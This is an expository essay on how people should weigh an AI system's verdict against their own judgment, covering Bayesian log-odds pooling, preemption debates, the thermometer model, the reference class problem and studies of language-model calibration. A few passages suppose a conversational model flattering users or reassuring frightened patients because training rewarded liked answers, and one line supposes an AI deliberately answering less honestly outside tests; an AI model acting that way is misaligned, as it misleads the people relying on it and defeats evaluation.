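where p is the source's chance of being right on this kind of question. Count the weight as positive if the source answers yes and negative if it answers no, and add everything up. If the sum is above zero, the best answer is yes. This is Bayes' rule in odds form after taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the AI has a weight of 2.20, and the user has a weight of 2.94 on plain leases and 0.56 on the others. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero.

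With only two sources, following the rule means accepting the answer of whichever is more reliable on the question. The sizes of the weights begin to matter when there is a third. Suppose the user answers "yes" and knows only their overall 70% record, which gives their answer a weight of 0.85. A friend who is right on 85% of leases, with a weight of 1.73, also answers "yes". Neither outweighs the AI alone, but their combined weight is 2.58 against the AI's 2.20, which makes "yes" about 59% likely. If the AI's verdict had replaced the user's reading, only the friend's answer would count against it, and the user would conclude "no". So the preemption view and the total evidence view can lead to different answers, even when the user is always less reliable than the AI.

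The rule works as stated only if yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they aren't, one adds the logarithm of the prior odds. Each source must also be as accurate when the true answer is yes as when it is no, and the sources' errors must be independent within each kind of lease. The rule treats every mistake as equally serious. Finally, the figures must be correct, so the user needs to have checked enough plain leases to establish the 95%, and not just remember them as easy.

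### The verdict as an undercutting defeater

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a limited preemption view that doesn't need the track record argument. Their view relies on the idea of a defeater, which is information that takes away the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the belief is false. An undercutting defeater shows that some evidence doesn't support what it seemed to support. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, describes Fred, who sees widgets that look red and then learns from a trustworthy colleague that a red light is shining on them. Fred hasn't learned that the widgets are some other colour, but their looking red is no longer evidence that they are red, however many times he looks.

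Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict gives a layperson a reason to believe it and also a reason to stop using their own evidence on the question. For example, Sara, a school pupil, learns that Einstein denied that there is always an absolute fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein has probably considered all the evidence she has, and he is much better at assessing it. If she adds her own experience to his verdict, her credence will differ at least slightly from his. The difference will most likely be a mistake, because she will have counted some evidence twice, used evidence that he had good reason to dismiss, or given it the wrong weight.

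The argument applies only under three conditions:

- The layperson has no reason to think they hold relevant evidence that the expert lacks. The user who has heard about the side letter fails this condition.
- The layperson has no reason to think the expert's judgment rests on considerations from outside the expert's field.
- The layperson has no reason to think the evidence permits more than one rational answer.

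Grundmann expects laypeople facing experts to typically meet these conditions. He also accepts that undercutting comes in degrees, so if Sara had only weak evidence that somebody was an expert, their verdict would only partly defeat her reasons. His book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) develops the view, explaining preemption as a form of higher-order defeat and answering ten common challenges to it. Its abstract on PhilPeople also describes expert testimony as "partly" preempting what laypeople can work out for themselves.

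Grundmann's *How to Respond Rationally to Peer Disagreement* gives a clear case of higher-order defeat. Judith does a calculation correctly, then learns that she has probably taken a drug that impairs her thinking. She should lose confidence in the result, yet the figures she started from still prove it, and the fact about the drug doesn't weaken the proof. Grundmann concludes that the news about the drug must mean she can no longer rely on her calculation, and that a view on which evidence only accumulates can't explain this.

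This is a good reason for the user to stop relying on their own reading of the clause, but not to ignore the fact that someone with a 70% record read the lease and answered "yes". Grundmann makes a similar distinction in the same article when he discusses two friends who disagree about a sum. He accepts that when a competent person reaches an answer, this is evidence in addition to the calculation itself. The 79% figure is based only on evidence of this kind, namely the two records and the two answers, and not on the wording of the lease.

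Whether the user's answer adds anything to the AI's verdict depends on how their mistakes overlap. Suppose the user is right on 75% of the leases the AI gets right and 25% of those it gets wrong, which makes 70% overall. The two then disagree on 25 leases in 100, and the AI is right on 22.5 of these, or 90%. A user who adopts the AI's 90% has the correct credence. But if the errors are independent, the user is right on 70% of the leases the AI gets wrong, and a credence of 90% is 11 points too high.

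Sara's case makes preemption look compelling because it resembles the first pattern. Her everyday impression of simultaneity would be the same whether or not Einstein had made a mistake, so it can't help her detect one, whereas a fresh reading of a lease sometimes can reveal a mistake. In *Yet Another Argument Against Preemption*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Schurz reach a similar conclusion formally. They argue that the preemption principle of Grundmann and colleagues is false, given reasonable assumptions from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it.

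### Evidence that the authority has not weighed

Critics of preemption often begin by pointing out that no authority knows everything. Jäger retells a story by Bocheński, a philosopher who trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculations Bocheński chose a route and an altitude of 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the trip by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without explaining. Bocheński obeyed, but he could not tell whether the instructor had considered the reasons behind the original plan.

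Constantin and Grundmann reply that an authority's field doesn't include questions that the layperson can settle at least as well. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, and you look up at a clear sky and can't see it. You may rely on your own observation, because the astronomer is no better than you at seeing whether a comet is overhead. Jäger finds it odd that if you do see the comet, the question has also left the astronomer's field, so the astronomer seems to lose authority by being proved right.

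The consequence is less odd if one defines authority by method, as Grundmann does. The astronomer is still the better predictor of comets and has lost no credibility. But this reply makes the preemption view harder to apply. Before letting a verdict replace their reasons, the user must ask whether they have a method at least as good as the AI's on this question. Using the log-odds rule would require the same comparison.

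Defenders of preemption also argue that users who weigh their own reasons alongside the AI's verdict count those reasons twice. If the user and the AI both rely on clause 14, the AI's verdict already reflects that clause. Jäger replies that clause 14 is one reason and the fact that the authority reached its view partly because of it is another, and he sees no bar to combining them. The two reasons are indeed different, but they can still carry the same information, like the barking of two dogs that always bark together. Double counting is therefore a serious danger if the AI has already taken full account of the clause, and a smaller one if the AI sometimes misreads clauses that the user reads correctly.

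Katherine Dormandy's argument, which Jäger also reports, concerns cases in which you and the authority agree. Suppose the only reason you have for a claim p is that an authority believes it. Call this situation e₁. In a second situation, e₂, you also have a good reason of your own, r. The authority's belief and r are consistent and logically independent, and neither makes the other less likely. Dormandy argues that p is then more probable in the second situation:

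P(p | e₂) > P(p | e₁)

Preemption would have you give up this extra support, because it tells you to set r aside even though r favours the authority's answer.

The lease figures support Dormandy if the errors are independent, because the user's agreement then raises the chance that the AI is right from 90% to about 95%. But logical independence isn't enough to produce this gain. In the example where the user is right on only a quarter of the AI's mistakes, the two agree on 75 leases in 100 and are right on 67.5 of them, so the chance that the AI is right stays at 90% when they agree.

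### Understanding, bad authorities and advisers

Jäger's own main objection is that people want understanding from authorities as well as truth. Understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together, including how much each consideration counts for or against a claim. Good teachers usually want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than replace those reasons with the teacher's opinion. Jäger calls someone who helps in this way a Socratic authority, because Plato's Socrates improved other people's understanding without claiming to know the answers.

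Jäger's objection matters little to a tenant who will only ever read one lease, but it matters more to a trainee lawyer, who needs to learn why "no" was the right answer. The trainee can still accept the AI's verdict on today's lease and study the arguments afterwards, because preemption restricts which reasons may support a belief but lets people think about the others. The objection is therefore stronger evidence that preemption is an incomplete account of what authorities are for than that it gives the wrong answer in a particular dispute.

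Lackey is more concerned with bad authorities. A person who grew up among white supremacists may reflect in ways the group has shaped, and so may conscientiously judge that its teachings will survive their reflection better than anything they could work out alone. By Zagzebski's standard, that person would be rational to let the group's word replace their own reasons. Jäger replies that an authority must really be in a better position to know, so the group's leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people who can't tell real authorities from false ones. The user with the lease has some protection if somebody has checked the AI's record against outcomes the AI had no part in deciding.

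Lackey also points out that someone who loses faith in an authority may have little else to rely on, because they have set aside other evidence for years and seen no need to look for more. Another of her papers, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, adds the problem of experts who prey on those who defer to them.

Lackey would rather treat every expert as an adviser, whose testimony is evidence to weigh with other evidence. Courts already do this. Jurors hear experts from both sides and must reach their own verdict, and they would be largely unnecessary if an expert's word settled the matter. An adviser should also be able to explain her advice and answer questions about it. Lackey imagines an oncologist who hasn't seen a patient's test results but tells him he has pancreatic cancer, relying only on the word of a competent colleague. She may know that the diagnosis is true,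 but she shouldn't simply assert it, because she can't answer his questions. A lawyer who passes on an AI's verdict about a lease she hasn't read is in the same position.

Lackey expects her account to help people choose between experts who disagree. A layperson who can't tell which of two experts is more reliable can often tell which one explains the subject more clearly or listens better. These qualities are weak guides to whether a language model is reliable, as is a confident tone. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, and for the user with the lease, the AI's track record is much better evidence of reliability than the quality of its explanation.

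### Lange's rule for AI

Lange applies this debate to AI. He borrows the idea of artificial epistemic authority from Rico Hauswald, who holds that an authority must be better placed to provide reliable knowledge but need not have beliefs. By that standard, some AI systems may be authorities. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* describes this approach as revising existing concepts to suit AI. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, also think AI could be a source of authority, while *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that accurate prediction amounts to real expertise. Even if an AI can be an authority, its verdicts need not replace a person's own reasons. Jäger counts Hauswald himself among the critics who think such preemption is never appropriate.

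"AI preemptionism" is Lange's name for the view that a recognised artificial authority's output, within its domain, should replace the user's own reasons. He sees its appeal, since some narrow systems are more accurate than people and never get tired. But many systems give verdicts without usable reasons, so a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of such a verdict has a diagnosis without understanding what supports it. Lange therefore proposes counting the output as one contributory reason, which the user combines with their own. In practice, the user should defer except in four situations, where they should withhold or reconsider deference.

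The table applies Lange's four conditions to leases and sets them beside the exceptions that a limited preemption view already allows.

| Lange's condition | Example | Limited preemption view |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the AI's validated domain | The tests covered flats, and this is a shop | An expert has authority only where they are more reliable than you |
| Evidence suggests bias or recurring errors | An audit finds that the AI often misreads break clauses | Independent evidence can defeat a source's authority |
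| A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees | A specialist lawyer says the tenant may leave | Disagreement among authorities is evidence a layperson may use |
| The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider | The side letter | The verdict doesn't preempt evidence that the expert lacks |

Lange and Grundmann give nearly the same advice. In an ordinary dispute, where the user and the AI have read the same twelve pages, none of the four conditions holds, so the user should defer under Lange's rule. Grundmann would agree unless the wording permitted two reasonable answers, an exception Lange doesn't list. Lange says the user's reasons still count, but here they can't change which answer the user accepts.

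Lange expects his rule to preserve experts' skills, since somebody has to notice when an exception applies. For the same reason, he thinks it supports human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as morality. But Grundmann's view also has exceptions that somebody must notice. A user who never thinks about the lease won't realise that the side letter matters, whichever view they hold. So these benefits count against unlimited preemption, but they don't favour Lange's rule over limited preemption.

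The views differ more over how confident to be. A user who lets the AI's verdict replace their own reading will be 90% confident that the tenant must pay. A user who weighs both will be 79% confident, if the two readings' errors are independent, and so has more reason to pay for a second opinion. Lange's rule doesn't settle which figure is right, although his description of the verdict as one reason among several is a better fit for the 79% figure. The views also differ in the case of the friend with the 85% record, where preemption leads the user to "no" and weighing leads to "yes". Under Lange's rule, the user should hold back if 85% is "comparably reliable" to 90%, but he doesn't say how close two records must be.

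The plain leases are a problem for both rules. The user is right on 95% of them and the AI on 90%, but these leases fall within the AI's tested domain, nobody has found a bias, no other authority disagrees, and the user has no evidence that the AI lacks. Under a literal reading of Lange's rule, the user should therefore defer and give up the extra percentage point. Both rules can recover it by treating plain leases as a separate domain, in which the AI isn't the user's superior. But a user who keeps dividing domains this way ends up comparing reliabilities on each kind of question, as the log-odds rule requires.

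Lange's fourth condition is also the easiest to misuse, because almost any consideration can seem like one the AI plausibly overlooked, especially when its answer is short. An AI that doesn't mention clause 14 may still have considered it and found it irrelevant. Lange suggests putting such reasons to the AI and asking for an updated assessment. A user who treats every unmentioned clause as new evidence and overrides the AI each time will lose accuracy unless they are right in more than half of those cases.

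## Is the AI a measuring instrument or a party to the disagreement?

Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system is more like a measuring instrument or a party to the disagreement. On the first view, the weight its verdict deserves depends only on its error rates. On the second, the AI is a party because it has assessed the evidence and can give reasons and answer objections. For example, a user who thinks a chatbot has overlooked clause 14 can point the clause out and ask again, which isn't possible with a thermometer. The 79% figure is based on the first view, applied to both the AI and the user.

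### Two thermometers

In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), Roger White says that we treat people as thermometers when we use their beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts. He asks whether we should view our own beliefs the same way, as an outsider would view the readings of two thermometers. If so, it seems we can't reasonably trust our own convictions over someone else's unless we already had some reason to think ourselves more likely to be right. White uses probability to suggest that this predicament may not be as bad as it seems.

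A thought experiment by Earl Conee supports the outsider's view. You learn that equally good experts disagree about some claim X, but you don't know what X is. You then learn that you are one of the experts who accept it. Conee thinks this gives you no better reason to accept X. Likewise, if one reader of the lease has been right 70% of the time and says "yes", and another has been right 90% of the time and says "no", learning that you are the first reader doesn't make "yes" any more likely.

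Berislav Marušić and Stephen White (2023), in *Disagreement and alienation*, answer that it matters how you find out. If you find out by learning what X is, you also recall your reasons for accepting it, and you will naturally think they favour X. If you find out without learning what X is, your situation is unlike an ordinary disagreement, in which you can see the arguments. This is a fair criticism of Conee's example, but it doesn't help the user much, because their reasons for "yes" look good to them in all 34 disputes, including the 27 in which the AI is right.

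Treating both sides as thermometers doesn't always mean giving equally reliable sources equal weight, as Roush (2009) also concludes in *Second guessing*. A source can wrongly say "yes" or wrongly say "no", and its overall accuracy doesn't show how often it makes each error. Suppose half of all leases let the tenant leave early. The user gets 90% of these right but only 50% of the others, because they tend to read leases in the tenant's favour, so they are right 70% of the time overall. A friend gets 70% of each kind right. When the user says "yes" and the friend says "no", the user has a 44% chance of being right. When their answers are reversed, the user's chance is 68%, because this user rarely says "no" by mistake.

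The same bias also affects how likely the AI is to be right in a dispute. If the AI gets 90% of each kind of question right, it has an 83% chance of being right when the user says "yes" and it disagrees, but only a 64% chance when the user says "no". The 79% figure averages the two kinds of dispute, so a user who knows which way they lean should use the figure for the answer they gave.

### Enoch's reply

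David Enoch rejects the idea that you can treat yourself merely as a "truthometer", a device with a certain probability of tracking the truth. Lee's *When Self-Trust and Peer-Trust Collide* illustrates the argument with a disagreement about chocolate mousse. Lee thinks the mousse contains one brand of chocolate, and Solomon, whom Lee has always considered an equally good judge, thinks it contains another. To decide what to believe, Lee must rely on how things seem to him, even when judging how reliable Solomon is. Much of his evidence about Solomon's reliability is how often Solomon has seemed to him to be right. Solomon now seems to be wrong, so Enoch concludes that Lee should trust him somewhat less than before, unless Lee has a special reason not to, such as being drunk.

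Critics object that Solomon could say the same about Lee. Enoch replies that Lee doesn't trust Solomon less just because they disagree, since the disagreement alone would count equally against both of them. Lee's reason is that the chocolate is the first brand and Solomon denies it. Lee isn't persuaded by this reply, because he knows that he makes mistakes about chocolate and that, from Solomon's point of view, Lee is the one who is wrong. Both facts are part of Lee's evidence, so he can't ignore them just because he has to reason from his own point of view.

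Enoch's argument is even weaker when the other party is an AI whose accuracy has been checked. Suppose researchers compared the AI's answers on 200 leases with court rulings, and 180 were correct. Even if the user counts today's dispute as a definite error, the AI's record falls only from 90% to 89.6%, still far better than the user's. If researchers had checked only ten leases and found nine correct answers, counting the dispute as an error would lower the AI's record from 90% to about 82%.

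A user who had no outside check and judged the AI's answers by their own would be badly misled. The user and the AI agree on 66 leases in 100, so the AI would seem to be right 66% of the time and the user 100%. In fact, the AI is right 90% of the time and the user 70%. The more a user's opinion of an AI comes from their own impressions of its answers, the less useful that opinion is in a dispute.

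Enoch is right that nobody can treat themselves as an instrument in every respect. The user can treat their reading of the lease as the output of a 70% reliable device, but they must still do the arithmetic and judge whether the AI's record applies to this lease. Marušić and White similarly argue that at some stage you have to draw a conclusion from the evidence, not just note that you tend to draw it. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating our reasoning as an instrument also fails when we are rationally uncertain about what rationality itself requires. The user has a more ordinary doubt about whether they misread a clause, and a record of past misreadings is good evidence about that.

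### Reasoning together

Marušić and White have a different objection to the thermometer picture. They think it is the wrong way to treat a colleague. Suppose two detectives are investigating a jewel theft together, and one suspects the butler while the other suspects the nephew. If the second detective treats the first one's opinion as evidence, it becomes another clue, like the footprints in the garden. But the first detective can't use that clue, because her own opinion isn't one of her reasons for suspecting the butler. If the second detective relies on it, the two can't reach a shared conclusion on shared grounds. Marušić and White therefore think that people who inquire together should leave each other's opinions out of the evidence and re-examine the rest of it together. Until they agree, what they owe each other as partners gives each of them a reason to keep an open mind.

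A user probably doesn't owe this to a chatbot. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a widely accepted view that scientists who collaborate must trust one another, and that trust is possible only between agents whom others can hold accountable. An AI that misreads a lease can't apologise in any way that matters or lose its licence. If people can rely on an AI but not trust it in this sense, the user wrongs nobody by treating its verdict as a clue. Leaving the verdict out would also make the user more likely to misjudge the lease, because they would have to go by the arguments alone, and they judge such arguments less well than the AI does.

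Going back over the evidence with the AI is still useful, because a conversational model can quote the clause it relied on and the user can read it. The user can also count the AI's verdict as evidence, since they have no partnership that this could damage.

### Expert, authority or tool

Much of the current debate is about whether AI resembles a human expert. A patient usually can't follow a specialist's reasoning, and nobody can fully follow a neural network's, so some philosophers argue that people should trust both in the same way. Boisseau (2026, abstract on PhilPeople) disputes this. In her view, being somewhat opaque doesn't make experts and AI systems the same kind of "black box" or entitle them to the same blind trust.

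Majszak and Sartori reply that they meant the analogy to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI is a new kind of case, in which something could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Boisseau is right that opacity is no reason to trust anything, since a broken thermometer can be opaque too. But a good record can justify trusting an AI without the analogy to instruments. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that people can appropriately trust an AI system nobody can explain, provided they have sound inductive grounds, such as a long series of correct results.

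In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini argue that AI systems aren't experts because they lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that expertise requires. According to *New Publication*, a notice about the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, they allow AI only a weak kind of authority in certain contexts. But they think that a person who has properly made an AI system their own forms a hybrid with it, and that this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. This view could help a patient decide whether to trust a doctor who works with AI, but it doesn't help the doctor decide what to believe when she and the AI disagree, because she is part of the hybrid.

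Hauswald bases his case for artificial authorities on deference rather than expertise. According to Ian Bell's thesis, *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Hauswald finds that people already defer to things that don't testify or have no beliefs. Bell proposes a less drastic solution than revising the concept of authority. Testimony normally requires an intention to communicate, which current AI systems probably lack, so Bell would treat an AI *as if* it were a human witness and then ask which similarities and differences matter for the question at hand. This is a sensible way to treat an AI as a party to the disagreement, because it doesn't require settling whether a chatbot has beliefs.

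Hirmiz (2024), in *The epistemic role of AI decision support systems*, argues that medical AI systems are neither superiors, inferiors nor peers of the clinician, and calls them "epistemic nudges". But if a superior is a source that you judge more likely to be right, a system with a better record can be a superior whatever we call it. Hirmiz's category makes more sense as a proposal about what role the system should have in a clinic and who should be responsible for its mistakes.

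Kerasidou and Kerasidou (2026), in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, go further and argue that medical AI should submit to the authority of medical practice. They base that authority on medicine's scientific method, which looks for causes, whereas AI finds statistical correlations. A system can diagnose a disease from signs that reliably accompany it, but predicting what a drug would do requires knowing what causes what. Correlations can also disappear when circumstances change. If an AI has learned that patients photographed with a certain camera are usually sicker, its accuracy may fall sharply when the hospital replaces the camera.

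### The same diagnosis from two systems

Whether a system counts as an instrument or a party matters less to a doctor than what she can do with it. Suppose she examines a mole and thinks there is a 20% chance that it is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. She could send a photograph to an image classifier, a program with fixed settings that sorts pictures into categories. It flags 90% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. Or she could ask a conversational model with the same error rates a standard question about the photograph. The figures are invented, and both systems' errors are independent of hers.

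Whichever system she uses, the answer is "melanoma". That answer is nine times as likely if the mole is a melanoma as if it isn't, so her odds of melanoma go from 1:4 to 9:4, or about 69%. At this stage, it makes no difference whether she thinks of the system as an instrument or a party to the disagreement.

The patient then mentions that the mole hasn't changed in twenty years. Suppose this is six times as common with harmless moles as with melanomas. The classifier accepts only photographs, so the doctor must allow for the history herself. The odds of melanoma fall to 9 to 24, a probability of about 27%. This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the mole's age. If it often flags old, harmless moles, 27% is too high.

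She can tell the conversational model about the history and ask again. Suppose that in tests of such cases, the model repeats "melanoma" for 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. If it repeats the diagnosis, her credence rises from 27% to 60%. If it withdraws the diagnosis, her credence falls to about 9%. The second answer is useful only because the model repeats a correct diagnosis more often than an incorrect one. If it withdraws both equally often, for example because it tends to agree with users, her credence should stay at 27%.

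The conversational model can also give a reason that the doctor can check. If it mentions an irregular lower edge, she can look at the mole through a lens and may find that the irregularity is a pen mark. The edge may not be what led the model to its answer, but looking at it still tells her something about the mole. A classifier may highlight part of the photograph, which shows her where to look but not what is supposed to be wrong there.

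The classifier's error rates are easier to establish than a conversational model's. It gives the same output for the same photograph every time, so a test on local patients remains a good guide until the patients or the equipment change. A conversational model's answer can depend on the wording of the question, and the company that runs it may replace the model at any time. Suppose the doctor asks, "This looks harmless, doesn't it?" and the hint lowers the share of melanomas the model flags from 90% to 70%, and the share of harmless moles it flags from 10% to 5%. If it still answers "melanoma", this is stronger evidence than the same answer to a neutral question, and it raises her credence in melanoma from 20% to 78%. If it answers "harmless", her credence should fall only to about 7%, compared with 3% if she had asked the neutral question.

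A doctor who always asks the conversational model the standard question and never follows up is using it as an instrument. She gains a known error rate but loses the chance to give the model further evidence. Without error rates, the thermometer picture gives little guidance. *Some Resistance to the Idealized Thermometer Model* (2016) discusses a simple thermometer model that gives no result for some disagreements, and an idealised one meant to deal with them. The paper suggests that the idealised model is similarly incomplete.

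The company that sells a classifier has a stake in the diagnosis, even though the classifier itself has none. If the company fears lawsuits over missed cancers, it may adjust the classifier to flag more moles, including more harmless ones. This bias affects every photograph, so the error rates include it, and a doctor who knows those rates has already allowed for it. A conversational model's bias may appear only in some conversations. If its training rewarded answers that users liked, it might reassure a patient who sounds frightened but give the correct diagnosis to a researcher who submits the same photograph. A test on anonymous photographs would miss this, so the doctor would need to know how the model performs when patients ask it themselves.

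## How reliable is the AI on this particular question?

The user with the lease reached 79% by combining their own 70% record with the AI's 90% record. Both records are averages over many leases, but the user is judging one. If the AI is more accurate on leases for flats than for shops, or less accurate on leases from before 1990, 90% may be the wrong figure for this lease. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group of past questions you use to estimate reliability on a new one, and every question belongs to many such groups.

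### One question, many success rates

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an AI whether a street musician may deduct the cost of a dog that performs in the act. Here are some of the AI's success rates, with made-up figures:

| Reference class | AI right |
|---|---|
| Questions in a general-knowledge benchmark | 88% |
| Questions about tax | 92% |
| Yes/no questions about whether an expense is deductible | 95% |
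| Deductibility questions about animals | 60% |
| Deductibility questions that hint at the answer | 81% |

All five figures can be correct at once, so the bookkeeper still has to decide which one to use for the dog. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who defined probability as long-run frequency, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By that rule, the figure for animals is better than the figure for tax in general. But suppose the bookkeeper asked, "She can claim the dog, can't she?" This question is about an animal and hints at the answer. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower, and the bookkeeper can't use the rule to choose between their figures of 60% and 81%. There may be no record of how the AI handles questions that belong to both classes.

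Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide belief, not only those that define probability by frequencies. He thinks part of the problem disappears once we accept that a probability is always relative to a description. On this view, the AI has one chance of being right given that the question is about tax and another given that it is about an animal, and neither is simply "the" chance. But he concedes that we still need to know which description to use when forming a belief. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) likewise argues that calling probabilities credences doesn't solve the problem. A doctor who describes a patient's chance of recovery as a credence must still decide which facts about the patient should determine it.

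### An average of 95%

The choice of class can reverse the advice. Suppose the bookkeeper is right on 80% of deductibility questions and the AI on 95%. Nine tenths of the questions are routine, such as those about train fares and laptops, and the AI gets 99% of these right. The other tenth are unusual, like the one about the dog, and the AI gets only 59% of them right. The bookkeeper gets 80% of each kind right. If their errors are independent within each kind, 1,000 questions will on average turn out like this:

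| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| AI right, bookkeeper wrong | 178.2 | 11.8 | 190 |
| Bookkeeper right, AI wrong | 7.2 | 32.8 | 40 |
| Disagreements | 185.4 | 44.6 | 230 |
| AI right when they disagree | 96% | 26% | 83% |

A bookkeeper who knows only the overall records will be 83% confident in the AI during every dispute. That is correct on average, but it is too low for disputes over routine questions and far too high for disputes over unusual ones, where she is nearly three times as likely as the AI to be right. Unusual questions make up 10% of all questions but 19% of disagreements, because 41 of the AI's 50 errors are on them. A disagreement is therefore some evidence that the question is unusual, though the question is still probably routine.

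If the bookkeeper could always tell which questions were unusual, she could trust herself on those and the AI on the rest. She would get 971 answers right, compared with 950 if she always followed the AI. But as with the plain leases, mistaken overrides can cancel the gain, and here routine disputes are about four times as common as unusual ones. Overriding the AI will lower her accuracy unless the sign she uses to identify unusual questions is at least eight times as common among them as among routine ones. For example, if she recognizes 90% of the unusual questions but also mistakes 15% of the routine ones for unusual, she will get only 943 right.

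Questions that look routine to a person may be hard for an AI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in each of ten trials, and some answers from other models were as high as seven.

### Narrow classes and pooled records

The drawback of Reichenbach's advice is that narrow classes contain few past questions. Suppose the AI has answered ten questions about animals and got six right. A standard 95% confidence interval for its long-run success rate then runs from about 31% to 83%. That range includes 80%, the rate above which the bookkeeper should side with the AI in a yes/no dispute, so ten questions are too few for her to decide. She would need roughly 370 to estimate a rate of about 60% to within five percentage points.

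Searching for a narrow class after seeing the verdict is even riskier. Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time on every kind of question, and the bookkeeper looks through its record on 20 kinds, with ten questions in each. About five times in six, the AI will have scored 80% or lower on at least one kind by chance. If she wants a reason to reject the verdict about the dog, she can probably find one. She should choose the class before she learns that the AI disagrees with her.

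More data would help, but it can't show that a class is narrow enough. Ideally, dividing the class further in any way would leave the success rate unchanged. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* points out that nobody can verify this for every possible division with finite data.

Statisticians often compromise by moving the figure for a small class towards the overall average, which they call shrinkage. If the AI got k of n questions in the class right, and its overall success rate is p, one common estimate is

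(k + m × p) / (n + m)

Here m is how many questions the overall record counts as. If the AI got six out of ten questions in the class right, its overall rate is 95% and m = 20, the estimate is 83%. If it got 60 out of 100 right, the estimate is 66%, because the overall rate affects the estimate less when the class is larger.

The difficulty is choosing m, which should be small if the AI's accuracy varies a lot between kinds of question. A value of 20 suits a system whose accuracy typically differs from its average by about 5 points. Suppose instead that the AI's accuracy is 99% on nine tenths of the kinds of question and 59% on the rest. The typical difference is then 12 points, so m should be about 2.3, which gives an estimate of 67% for animals. A bookkeeper who used 20 would get 83%, conclude the AI was slightly better than her on animals, and follow it on questions where she should trust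 herself.

Shrinkage reduces the average error across many kinds of question, but it can make the AI look more reliable than it is on the kinds it answers worst. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* similarly concludes that statistical methods can efficiently reduce the reference class problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. Relying on either a narrow or a pooled record also means assuming that the AI performs in use as it did in tests, which may be false if it deliberately answers less honestly in some situations.

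### The AI's stated confidence

The bookkeeper could ask the AI how sure it is instead of choosing a class herself. If the AI is well calibrated on both routine and unusual questions, she can use its stated confidence without knowing what makes a question unusual. Good calibration on average isn't enough, because an AI that stated 95% for every expense would be 36 points too confident on the unusual ones.

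Current models tend to be overconfident, but to very different degrees. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test but underconfident on science trivia.

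Some newer models have a larger gap between stated confidence and accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of AI agents that answer questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the standard test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

This difference matters when the bookkeeper and the AI disagree. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol performed the same way on yes/no tax questions, with errors independent of hers. If she took the 98% at face value, she would be 92% confident that the AI was right, but the correct figure would be 53%.

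She also can't assume that the most accurate model is the best calibrated. It wasn't in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions using the Brier score, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Two models scored better than the human tester, so good calibration is possible, at least on multiple-choice questions.

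*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found even larger differences. To measure calibration error, it grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 had errors of 12 or 13 percentage points, while some other models were usually off by 70 to 90. At GPT-5.2's highest confidence level, the gap was under one point. A user could therefore rely on that confidence level for such proofs, but this may not hold for another model or task.

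### Hard and unfamiliar questions

Confidence usually falls as questions get harder, but not by enough. Michael and colleagues gave models a person's sex and current age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from US life tables. For a margin of one year, the average stated probability was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The models were therefore overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest, as people tend to be.

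On this task, the correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the five models marketed as reasoning models and 0.48 for the six ordinary chat models. But more reasoning doesn't always help. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared models' stated confidence before and after solving a problem. Confidence generally fell and calibration improved, but a Claude model became much worse calibrated on logic problems.

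Unsolved mathematics is an extreme test of whether an AI can predict its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It estimated a probability for each, then tried to solve them. The researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. For the remaining 87, its estimates averaged 61.7%, but it solved 9, or 10.3%.

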